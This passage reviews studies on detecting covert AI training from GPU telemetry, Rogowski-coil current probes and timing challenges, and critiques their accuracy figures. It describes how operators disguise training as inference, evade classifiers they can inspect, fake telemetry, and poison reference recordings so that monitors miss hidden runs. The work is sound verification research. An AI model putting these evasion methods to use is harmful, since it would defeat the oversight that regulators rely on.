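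Finally, the studies differ in who supplies the labels. Copos and Peisert note that job logs often record only a program's file name, which may be as uninformative as "a.out", the default name for a newly compiled program. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by running every job themselves, and Karimi and colleagues avoided it by grouping jobs without using names. None of the studies measured how often users' own labels are wrong. Wrong labels would introduce errors into a classifier's training and cause some of its correct answers to be scored as errors.

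## Detecting training from a GPU's own telemetry

Most of the cluster studies identified programs that nobody was trying to hide. Rahman and Tajdari (June 2026) tried to detect hidden training, using readings that every recent NVIDIA GPU already provides. In each of five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then improved the detector. No other study in this field went through as many rounds.

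### From nine readings to a verdict

The detector reads nine signals from NVML once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the cores and the memory, and the data sent and received over the PCIe bus. None of them contains a model's weights or training data, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the GPU.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200 datacentre chip. The largest neural network they trained had 70 billion parameters.

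| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Other work, such as scientific computing, cryptomining and video processing | 185 |

For the main results, they divided each recording into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average and range of each signal. Another 15 measure whether utilisation, power or memory use repeats at intervals of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. The standard measure of this is autocorrelation:

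r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ(x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the reading at second t, x̄ is the average over the window and k is the interval. Suppose power stays at 700 watts for four seconds, drops to 400 for one second, and repeats this pattern six times. The autocorrelation is 0.83 at an interval of five seconds and −0.23 at two.

A training run with five-second steps could produce this pattern, but so could an inference server that handles requests in regular batches. Many training steps last only about a second, and readings taken once a second can't properly capture any cycle shorter than two seconds. The other 34 features include slower changes, such as growth in memory use, and relationships between signals, such as power relative to utilisation.

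The classifier is a random forest with 400 decision trees. For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two forests. The first uses all the features to separate AI from other work. The second separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so it can't memorise how much power a particular model draws on a particular chip.

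### What the 98.2% includes

Pooled accuracy across the nine GPUs was 98.2%, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

Rahman and Tajdari introduce these figures as the result for undisguised work, but according to their abstract, the 98.2% covers the whole collection of runs. The abstract must be right, because the figures come from 1,396 runs and only 983 runs were undisguised. At least 413 of the 421 disguised runs must therefore be included.

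The 98.2% figure therefore mixes easy and hard cases, and the classifier had probably learned from other runs that used the same disguises. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a new disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cite it as the average across all 20 families of disguise when the classifier hadn't seen the family before. That average was 92.2%.

For undisguised work alone, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on new runs when the training data included all nine GPUs. Average accuracy was 97.6% when they held out each workload in turn. The first figure may be higher because the training data could include other runs of the same workload. They ran each workload about nine times on average and randomly assigned whole runs, with all their windows, to the training or test set.

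The false-positive rate could also be higher in a real datacentre, because the test workloads didn't include a service that handles requests from many users at once. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, the timing of requests affected power traces more than any other factor, so a classifier trained without irregular traffic could easily misclassify it. The reported precision of 97.4% would also fall if training were rarer than in this collection.

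### Moving to another GPU

An inspector may have to monitor a GPU model that was missing from the classifier's training data. To test this case, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on data from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives both 99.4% and 99.8%.

Some of these tests were easier than they sound, because the nine GPU models include two versions of the A100 and two of the H100. When one version was left out, the other was still in the training data. The B200 is a better test, because the only other GPUs of its generation were consumer cards. Many of the workloads also ran on several GPU models, so the classifier had often been trained on the same workload on other hardware. The tests did not include chips from other makers, such as AMD or Google.

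Classifiers trained on data from a single GPU model were much less reliable. Those trained on one datacentre model were consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained only on a consumer card often scored below 50% on datacentre GPUs, which is worse than guessing. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could collect data from many GPU models. That is reasonable, but it means data from a cheap desktop card can't replace data from the hardware being monitored.

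Another study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, tries to distinguish language-model training from other workloads, including the training of image classifiers. It uses a one-class method, which learns what one type of workload looks like and rejects anything too different from it. All its recordings come from a single-GPU setup.

### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari created 20 families of disguise. In each round, they tested the new disguises against the existing classifier, then trained a new classifier on data that included them. Each new classifier had a 100% detection rate for every disguise in its training data.

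The paper also tested each family on a classifier that had not been trained on it. The paper is inconsistent about whether this classifier was trained on all the other families or only on those in the same and earlier rounds.

| Round | Type of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining without that family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the GPU's apparent workload | 6–96% | 59–100% |
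| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguises spread across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with access to the round 4 classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The third column shows how well detection might work when an inspector first meets a new kind of disguise, and the rate was sometimes as low as 6%. The last column shows how much it helps to have prepared for other disguises. Its figures may be too high for disguises invented by an outsider, because the same researchers wrote all the disguises using the same deep-learning library.

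The detection rates in the last column average 95.2% across the 18 families from the first four rounds. Including the two families from round 5, which had rates of 87.4% and 42.6%, lowers the average to 92.2%. Five of the 20 families had rates below 90%. The lowest rate outside round 5 was 59.1%, for a simple disguise from the first round.

These averages give each family equal weight, but an operator trying to hide training would choose the disguise that worked best. Rahman and Tajdari also give no false-positive rates for these tests, so retraining may have improved detection partly by making the classifier more likely to flag inference as training.

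The paper describes round 5 as a disaster scenario, such as a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But the classifier is being released publicly, and a developer could train a similar one from its own recordings. It would be safer to assume the operator has something close to the inspector's classifier.

Even round 5 doesn't show how well the detector would work against such an operator. The disguises exploited the round 4 classifier, but the 43–87% comes from its retrained successor, which the evader hadn't inspected. Another round might lower detection again. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds to find out whether detectors become generally harder to evade or an evader with access can always evade them. They didn't test evaders who write their own GPU kernels.

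### Why training on several GPUs was easier to detect

The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several GPUs, even for families it hadn't seen before. This result matters more than the single-GPU ones because large models need many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that the GPUs' exchange of results during training is hard to disguise.

They say the classifier learned to recognise this traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. But none of the nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could detect it only indirectly, for example through changes in power or utilisation while the GPUs wait for data.

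The test may also have been easier than the single-GPU ones. The four families form two closely related pairs, so when one family was held out, the classifier had probably trained on the other family in its pair. All the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine. Training across many machines uses other kinds of network connection, and Rahman and Tajdari expect such training to remain distinctive but haven't tested this.

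### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that physics makes training hard to hide. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference because of the backward pass. They conclude that it also takes three times as much energy, and that nobody can remove this difference without giving up training.

For a model with N weights, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, and a forward and backward pass together take about 6N. But a power sensor measures energy per second, and the observer doesn't know how many tokens the GPU is processing:

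power = energy per token × tokens per second

In this invented example, a GPU performs 480 trillion operations a second on a model with 8 billion weights.

| Work | Operations per token | Tokens per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 48 billion | 10,000 | 480 trillion |
| Reading prompts | 16 billion | 30,000 | 480 trillion |

The GPU does the same amount of arithmetic each second in training and inference, so it should draw about the same power. Inference processes three times as many tokens in that time.

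The three-to-one ratio doesn't always apply to energy per token either. Suppose the same GPU generates text for one user and can fetch 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory. It has to fetch all of the model's 16-bit weights, which occupy 16 billion bytes, for each token, so it can generate at most 300 tokens a second. Even if it drew half as much power as in training, it would use about 17 times as much energy per token.

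Measurements confirm that a busy inference server can draw as much power as a GPU can sustain. In *WattGPU*, Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez (2026) studied 42 language models on eight types of datacentre GPU. Assuming that the GPUs drew their full rated power gave a median error of 4.4% when they had a large batch of requests to process, but 190% when requests arrived one by one at low rates. A GPU's power draw therefore depends heavily on how much work is waiting for it, even if all the work is inference.

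A GPU's power draw also depends on the phase of inference. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that NVIDIA GPUs such as the A100 and H100 typically draw 50–60% as much power in decode as in prefill, while Cerebras chips draw the same in both.

Training doesn't always draw more power than inference. Rahman and Tajdari cite POLCA as evidence that inference uses less, but POLCA found more spare power in inference clusters largely because their servers peak at different times, which doesn't mean that an individual busy server draws less. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulations of whole facilities, the facility running inference peaked at 80% of its rated power and the one running training and fine-tuning at 73%, though those figures depend on the few workloads the team measured.

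Rahman and Tajdari's own results also show that training and inference overlap. They calculated the arithmetic intensity of 286 ways of running inference on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training. They conclude that a detector needs to look at how the signals change over time.

The energy argument is more useful for setting a limit on how much training an operator can hide. Disguising a training run doesn't remove the operations it requires, so if a GPU spends only a fifth of its time training, the run takes five times as many GPU-hours. Rahman and Tajdari say that such overhead makes these disguises unviable for the largest models, but they don't report how much each disguise slowed training.

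### Whether the readings are genuine

All these results assume that the operator hasn't tampered with the readings. This is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer doesn't control the software that collects the telemetry. It is much less safe when the observer is a regulator and the operator owns the machines. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can help if the operator can invent the numbers it receives.

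Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a regulator would need. The first is a way to read the values that the operator can't alter. The second is a signature on each transmission, made with a key built into the hardware, and a check that the operator isn't resending old readings. The third is proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. They didn't build or test any of these, and they describe the remaining problem as one of hardware security.

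Current GPUs provide part of this. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an NVIDIA GPU in confidential-computing mode can produce a signed attestation report that identifies its firmware and driver. The signing key comes partly from a secret built into the chip. Producing this report is different from signing every power reading.

In May 2026, NVIDIA made a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence generally available for its recent datacentre GPUs. Software on the operator's machines sends telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud (Converge Digest, 2026), and NVIDIA lists integrity checks and attestation among the service's main features. A regulator could perhaps build on a service like this. But it is meant to help operators manage their own GPUs, so a regulator would need evidence that it still worked when the operator was trying to deceive it.

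Genuine readings can also be inaccurate. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared NVIDIA's reported power with external measurements, testing more than 70 GPUs in total. They found errors of about 5%, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power during only 25% of the running time. When they ran the same short program four times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

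A classifier can learn to handle these gaps if they are the same in its training data and on the monitored GPU. But brief events, such as the power dip during an optimiser update, may fall between measurements. An update to the sensor's software could also change the readings even if the workload stays the same.

Rahman and Tajdari checked the readings from one desktop GPU against a smart plug that measured the power of the whole computer. For ordinary work, the correlation between the two was 0.895, and each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to an increase of about 0.97 watts at the plug. This suggests the GPU's readings were broadly accurate in their tests, but it doesn't show that another operator would report them honestly.

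The plug also measured extra power use that the GPU's telemetry missed. Four families of disguise made the computer's main processor work hard, so the computer apart from the GPU drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter on the whole machine could therefore expose some disguises that fool a GPU monitor. An inspector could also attach a current probe to the GPU's power cable, which avoids relying on the operator's software but requires physical access.

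### Testing a GPU that nobody trusts

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) consider the worst case, in which the operator may have altered both the computer and the GPU's software. The inspector sends the GPU a problem and times how long it takes to return the right answer, rather than reading a sensor. Other workloads running on the GPU compete for the same hardware and delay the answer, as one program delays another in the attacks on shared machines.

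| Test | What the GPU has to do | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs to a scrambling function until the output falls below a target | Cores and memory |
| Sequential delay | Square large numbers repeatedly, using each result in the next step | General-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Tensor Cores |
| Memory check | Process a large block of random data stored on the GPU | Whether the data is still in GPU memory |

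The inspector can set the difficulty of the hash search. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. But a GPU can finish early by chance, so the inspector needs many answers before drawing a conclusion. Completion times vary much less in the sequential test, because the GPU has to complete a fixed number of steps in order.

The memory check exploits the difference in speed between a GPU's own memory and the computer's main memory. If the operator moves the inspector's data to main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly

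ΔT ≈ S / B

where S is the amount of data and B is the number of bytes that the connection can carry each second. The inspector sends the checks at random times, so the operator can't simply move the data back just before each one.

Monfared and colleagues ran these tests on an older T4 GPU and an H100, alongside language models of various sizes. Larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory check on the H100 used 60 gigabytes of random data, and answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when that data was in main memory rather than the GPU's memory. Running Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model they tried, pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, which caused a visible delay.

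But these experiments don't show whether the tests could detect training. The competing work was language-model inference, and Monfared and colleagues didn't try to classify workloads. They set no formal thresholds and didn't measure false-positive or false-negative rates. Their study measures how busy a GPU is and whether data remains in its memory, although Rahman and Tajdari describe it as a study of detecting training.

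The tests also interfere with the GPU's normal work. The first three use extra power, and the hash search and sequential test noticeably slow inference. The memory check hardly affects speed but needs a large share of the GPU's memory. This could help an inspector, because if the inspector's data fills 60 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte GPU, only 20 remain for hidden work.

A correct answer also doesn't prove which GPU produced it. Monfared and colleagues propose using small differences in rounding to identify the model of GPU, but these differences can't distinguish one H100 from another. They accept this limitation because they mainly want to stop operators from sending the work to other kinds of hardware. An inspector who wanted to know what a particular GPU was doing would need another way to identify it.

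*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes optional memory checks. It relies mainly on evidence from network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. An inspector could use this data to check a sample of the operator's declared work by rerunning it.

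## Detecting training with a current probe on one GPU

An inspector who doesn't trust a GPU's own readings can measure the current in its power cable instead. Researchers tested this twice in 2026 on an H200 NVL, an NVIDIA datacentre GPU that the company Amodo Design hosts for security research. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier from examples of training, inference and other work. In November, Kimpson tried a model that learns only the work an operator has declared and flags everything else.

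### How a Rogowski coil measures current

The probe in both studies was a Rogowski coil, a loop of wound wire that fits around a cable without touching the metal inside. When the current changes, the changing magnetic field around the cable induces a voltage in the coil. IEEE's *Rogowski Coils (rcs)*, an explainer from an engineering association, gives this voltage as

E = M × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes, and M is a constant that depends on the coil's size and how tightly it is wound. One end of the wire runs back through the middle of the coil, which cancels the effect of currents outside the loop.

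Suppose M is 0.1 microvolt-seconds per amp and the current rises by 10 amps. If the rise takes 10 microseconds, the coil produces 0.1 volts. If it takes 10 milliseconds, the coil produces only 0.1 millivolts, but for a thousand times as long. A circuit called an integrator adds up the voltage over time and gets the same total in both cases, which shows that the current rose by the same amount. A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe can't show how much current was flowing before the rise.

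The probe detects changes in current that repeat at frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz. A training step can last about a second, so the overall rise and fall in current during a step is too slow to detect. But the current also ripples much faster than that, and the strength of this ripple depends on what the GPU is doing. The researchers measured the ripple's strength in two-millisecond slices, which gives a curve called the envelope that shows the phases of a training step.

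The probe also misses the current that the GPU draws through its slot in the computer, since it clips around the separate power cable.

### 930 recordings from one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current of one GPU as it ran 17 families of open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each ran in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the GPU processes several small batches before each weight update. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, and recorded each workload ten times. Each recording lasted five seconds, with about 10 million readings a second.

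| Class | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 510 | 54.8% |
| Inference | 170 | 18.3% |
| Non-AI work | 250 | 26.9% |

The classifier uses 30 features. Fourteen give the share of the signal's energy in each of 14 frequency bands, eight describe how the energy is spread across frequencies, and eight describe the signal's envelope, such as how often it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the signal's absolute strength. For example, doubling every reading would quadruple the energy in each band but leave the shares unchanged.

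As in the telemetry study, one random forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp kept all recordings of a model family together when they split the data, so they tested the classifier on model families that weren't in its training data. It reached 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955, compared with 54.8% and 0.24 for a classifier that labels every recording as training.

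The recordings were cleaner than an inspector's would be. Only one workload ran at a time, in a continuous loop. The researchers limited the number of small batches in gradient accumulation so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. With longer training steps, a five-second window could easily contain no update. Most of the non-AI workloads were single operations, such as sorting or matrix multiplication, rather than whole programs.

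The inference class also includes no token generation. It consists only of passes over sequences of 512 tokens, which is like prefill. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) describes token generation, or decode, as the dominant operation in serving language models. The 97% therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier could tell training from an ordinary chatbot service.

### Why the optimiser update stands out

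Most of a training step is heavy arithmetic. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each phase of a step took for six language models on a server with four A100s. The forward pass took 29–34% of each step, the backward pass took 58–65%, and updating the weights and synchronising the GPUs took 3–11%.

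That short update uses the chip very differently. AdamW, a common optimiser, stores two running averages for every weight and uses them to decide how far to move it. *MuonIO* (2026) counts 13 arithmetic operations per weight. For a similar optimiser, *NOVAK* (2026) counts seven memory accesses per weight, four reads and three writes, even when a single efficient program does the whole update. With 32-bit numbers, seven accesses move 28 bytes, so the update performs about half an operation per byte. The RTX 3070 laptop GPU needs about 79 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

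To estimate how long the update might last, suppose a GPU performs 480 trillion operations and moves 4.8 trillion bytes each second while training a model with 8 billion weights on eight sequences of 512 tokens.

| Phase | Work to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | 197 trillion operations | 410 milliseconds |
| Optimiser update | 224 billion bytes to move | 47 milliseconds |

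The update takes about a tenth of the step, and the arithmetic units spend nearly all of that time waiting for data, so they use less power. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* reports that memory operations draw significantly less power than computation on an H100. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that a test program limited by memory speed stayed below the full power limit on both the H100 and the H200, while programs limited by arithmetic reached it.

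This is the dip that marks training in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, and its energy is concentrated at low frequencies.

The depth of the dip probably depends on the GPU. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, the H200's memory drew up to about 220 watts and the H100's about 125 watts. The update keeps the memory busy, so total power should fall less on a chip whose memory draws more power. On the RTX 3070, where prefill and decode draw about the same average power, the dip might be hard to see. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one H200 and left other hardware to future work.

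### Why slower sampling works almost as well

Ten million readings a second, at two bytes each, add up to about 1.7 terabytes a day for one GPU, so Gargiulo and Kulp repeated the test with fewer readings.

| Readings a second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1,221,000 | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 305,000 | 96.1% | 0.949 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
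| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Capturing a ripple requires at least two readings per cycle, so 38,000 readings a second can capture ripples of up to 19 kHz. Almost all of the signal's energy is below 20 kHz, and the phases of training and inference differ most below 200 Hz. The faster readings mostly add detail that the classifier doesn't need. In separate recordings, Kimpson also found that 99.3% of the variance of a training trace was below 20 kHz.

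Accuracy was higher at 38,000 readings a second than at 76,000, so some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance. At 38,000, the lowest rate tested, a day's data would take up less than 7 gigabytes. That rate is still 38,000 times the rate at which the telemetry study sampled each of its signals, and Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test any rates in between.

### Training disguised as inference

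Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of disguised training, using four strategies on all 17 model families. Each strategy either changes the rhythm of training or mixes it with genuine inference. They tested three versions of the classifier. They trained the first only on undisguised workloads. They trained the second on three of the disguises as well, and tested it on the fourth. They trained the third on all four disguises, and tested it on model families left out of its training data.

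| Recordings | Honest work only | Disguise unseen | Model unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise B | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Disguise D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Disguise D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The figures are detection rates, and the ranges are 95% intervals reflecting variation between model families. Learning about other disguises helped wherever there was room for improvement. For disguise D, the interval was still 48–88%, so detection must have depended heavily on which model the operator was training. An inspector might face a new disguise and a new model at the same time, and none of the three versions tests that combination.

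Disguise D works because the optimiser update takes up only about 1% of the recording, while most of the classifier's features summarise the whole five seconds. If the envelope is at 10 during inference and falls to 3.2 for 50 milliseconds, its five-second average drops by less than 1%, which is easy to miss.

The added rule looks for the dip itself. It compares the lowest point of the envelope e, smoothed over 20 milliseconds, with the envelope's median:

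dip depth = 1 − (lowest smoothed value of e) / (median of e)

In the example, the depth is 1 − 3.2/10, or 0.68, which is also the typical depth that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for disguise D. Steady inference gives a depth close to zero. An idle or slowed GPU can also cause a deep dip, so the rule requires most of the energy in the dip to be at low frequencies as well. If a recording labelled as inference meets both conditions, the rule changes the label to training.

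This rule raised detection of disguise D to at least 98% for the version of the classifier that wasn't trained on it. But the researchers designed the rule after seeing where the classifier failed, so the disguise was no longer new to them. A fairer test would use another disguise, ideally designed by someone who knows about the rule.

The rule also causes false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on the honest recordings used to set it. When they set the threshold on some of the honest recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6, 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points for the three versions of the classifier. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so for a GPU running only permitted work, a 2.5-point increase would mean about 430 more false alarms a day, unless the inspector waited for several in a row before acting.

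Disguising training slows it down. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown, training throughput fell by 28–69% compared with undisguised full fine-tuning, so an operator would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many GPU-hours to process the same amount of training data. The smallest loss, 28%, came from disguise A, which every version of the classifier detected. For strategies that mix in inference, the figures may overstate the loss, because an operator with real customers would have to run some inference anyway.

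Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results for disguise D with the 42.6% detection rate that Rahman and Tajdari report for a similar disguise, and suggest that the probe's faster readings make evasion harder. That may be right, but the evader in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study had been able to inspect an earlier version of the classifier, an advantage nobody had against the current probe.

### Learning only the declared work

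A classifier like this one needs examples of forbidden work, and an operator may use a disguise that the inspector didn't anticipate. Kimpson tested an alternative proposed by Scher and Thiergart, in which the inspector compares later signals with recordings of permitted work from the operator's own GPU. A disguise then has to closely resemble the declared work, which is harder than not looking like training.

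Kimpson recorded current for 23.4 hours over 62 runs, taking about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling, and the forbidden work was training. Some training runs were undisguised, and others used one of five kinds of disguise. The disguises changed the training's timing or power use, or made it share the GPU with declared inference.

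The model that learns the declared work is an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate one window from the rest. Suppose a feature has the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40 in five windows. A random cut between 10 and 40 has a 90% chance of falling between 13 and 40, which separates the last window, and about a 3% chance of falling between 10 and 11, which separates the first. The forest makes such cuts on 25 features in 500 trees, and windows that need few cuts get a high score. The inspector flags windows that score above a threshold, which Kimpson set using separate recordings of declared work.

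This one-class model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not, although it was fitted without any examples of training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. Only the test-day results are held-out, because the 99.9% comes from recordings available while Kimpson was developing the method.

Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor. It examined a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five windows looked wrong. On the test day, training alternated with declared inference in episodes of between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, close to the shortest the three-window rule allows.

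Of the 188 episodes, 47 began while an earlier alarm was still on. Kimpson counted these 47 as detected because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes, but excluded them when calculating the delay. All the episodes used the same broad kind of disguise, so it is unknown how well the monitor works against the other kinds.

The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. The table also shows a classifier that Kimpson trained on labelled examples from the same GPU.

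| Work on the test day | Hours | Alarms from the one-class monitor | Alarms from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared decode | 0.475 | 0 | 3 |
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Undeclared non-AI work | 0.95 | 4, lasting 99.8% of the time | 0 |

If false alarms occur at random, seeing none in 0.475 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 an hour. An inspector responsible for thousands of GPUs would need a much tighter limit, and establishing it would require many more hours of recordings of busy inference. The test day contained no declared prefill, so the false-alarm rate for prefill is unknown.

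The last row shows how the two methods differ. The one-class monitor correctly reacts to non-AI work, since the operator hadn't declared it, but it can't distinguish that work from training because both get similar scores. It also flagged every window of a run that carried out training steps and then discarded the updates, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation rather than a verdict.

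The margin for detection was also small. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden training that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from random samples of the calibration runs, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. Even the highest of these values is below 0.658, but a different GPU or a busier service could eliminate the margin.

Signals can also shift from day to day. Kimpson recorded decode on four days, and the full model flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each at the start of a run. A simpler model trained on about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29% of decode on other days. An inspector should therefore record declared work over several sessions. A real operator with many models and changing traffic would have far more to declare than three workloads, and it is not yet known how much recording that would require.

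### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on two sets of reference recordings, one to train the forest to recognize declared work and one to set the threshold. It can fail if either set is incomplete or contains something it shouldn't.

If an operator declares decode and idling but the inspector records only decode, idling looks unfamiliar to the monitor and sets off alarms. In Kimpson's test of this case, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Alarms this frequent make the monitor useless, but they let the inspector see that something is wrong.

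The failure is harder to notice if the missing workload appears in the second set but not the first. In an example with invented scores, the threshold is the score that 5% of the second set exceeds, and half of that set is idling, which the forest was not trained on.

| | Forest learned idling | Forest never learned idling |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score for decode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical score for idling | 0.5 | 0.8 |
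| Threshold | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Hidden training, scoring 0.7 | Flagged | Missed |

Because half of the second set is idling, the top 5% of scores all come from idling, and the threshold rises to match. When Kimpson tried this with real recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it would look even better to an inspector than the working version.

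An operator could cause the same kind of failure deliberately by running training while the inspector records. The forest learns to treat training as normal if it gets into the first set, and the threshold rises if it gets into the second. In both cases, the monitor raises no alarm on declared work but misses hidden training.

One defence is to test the monitor on work that the inspector knows to be training. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the one with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17%, which would expose the problem. This test doesn't catch every corrupted reference, because honest training is easier to detect than disguised training, and a monitor can flag the honest kind but still miss the disguised kind. Kimpson recommends test cases that resemble declared work as closely as disguised training would.

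The inspector also has to make sure that the operator isn't training during the reference recording, and can't do this from the current alone. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is a real warhead.

### Testing the published classifiers on new recordings

Kimpson also tested whether Gargiulo and Kulp's approach worked on the new recordings by downloading all 1,610 of their traces and training two classifiers with their method. One was trained on the honest recordings alone and the other on both the honest and disguised ones. The table shows the share of windows that each classifier labelled as training.

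| Kimpson's recordings | Trained on honest work only | Also trained on disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Hidden training, run 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden training, run 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden training, run 3 | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers identified all of the honest training, and neither labelled decode as training, even though the original recordings contained no decode. But one missed a hidden run entirely, and the other labelled all of the declared prefill as training. An inspector using the second classifier would wrongly accuse an honest operator whenever a customer sent a long prompt.

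Learning from disguised training runs may have caused the second error. Some of these runs consist largely of inference, so a classifier that learns to label them as training may also mislabel ordinary inference as training. Neither failure was apparent from the original test results.

Averaging over prefill and decode windows could also have hidden the problem. Kimpson had decided beforehand that a classifier should flag at least 80% of honest training and no more than 20% of declared inference. The second classifier flagged 16.7% of declared inference, and it passed only because there were five times as many decode windows as prefill windows.

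Part of the failure may come from differences in measurement. Kimpson used 25 features instead of 30, a lower sampling rate and no filter to remove frequencies too high to record properly. Even on the original recordings, the rebuilt classifier reached 90.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.891, compared with the published 97% and 0.955. The models also differed in size, with 168 million parameters in one study and at least 4 billion in the other.

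But a further test suggests that measurement wasn't the only cause. Kimpson made 300 new recordings following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, with the same GPU and probe as in the other tests, and trained a third classifier on them. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.933 on held-out groups of these recordings. On the longer recordings, however, it detected only 0.6% of the hidden run that the first classifier had missed, and it flagged all of the declared prefill. Since the GPU and probe hadn't changed, the difference must have come mainly from the workloads and how they ran.

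Classifiers did much better once they had learned from the operator's declared work. Kimpson trained one on both the declared work and examples of training. It caught every window of that hidden run, although it had not learned that kind of disguise. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of decode on the test day, compared with 0.6% for the one-class model. Its weakest result was 76% detection, for one run of another disguise. Much of the one-class model's advantage over the published classifiers therefore comes from access to the operator's GPU and declared workloads, which a classifier can use too.

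## Simulated datacentre power and bounds on hidden computation

Monitoring a large cluster with current probes would take one probe for every GPU. A single meter on the building's power supply would be far easier to install and to protect from tampering. But datacentre operators keep recordings from such meters private, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated a datacentre's power draw and tested a detector of training workloads on the simulated data.

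### Why training has a rhythm

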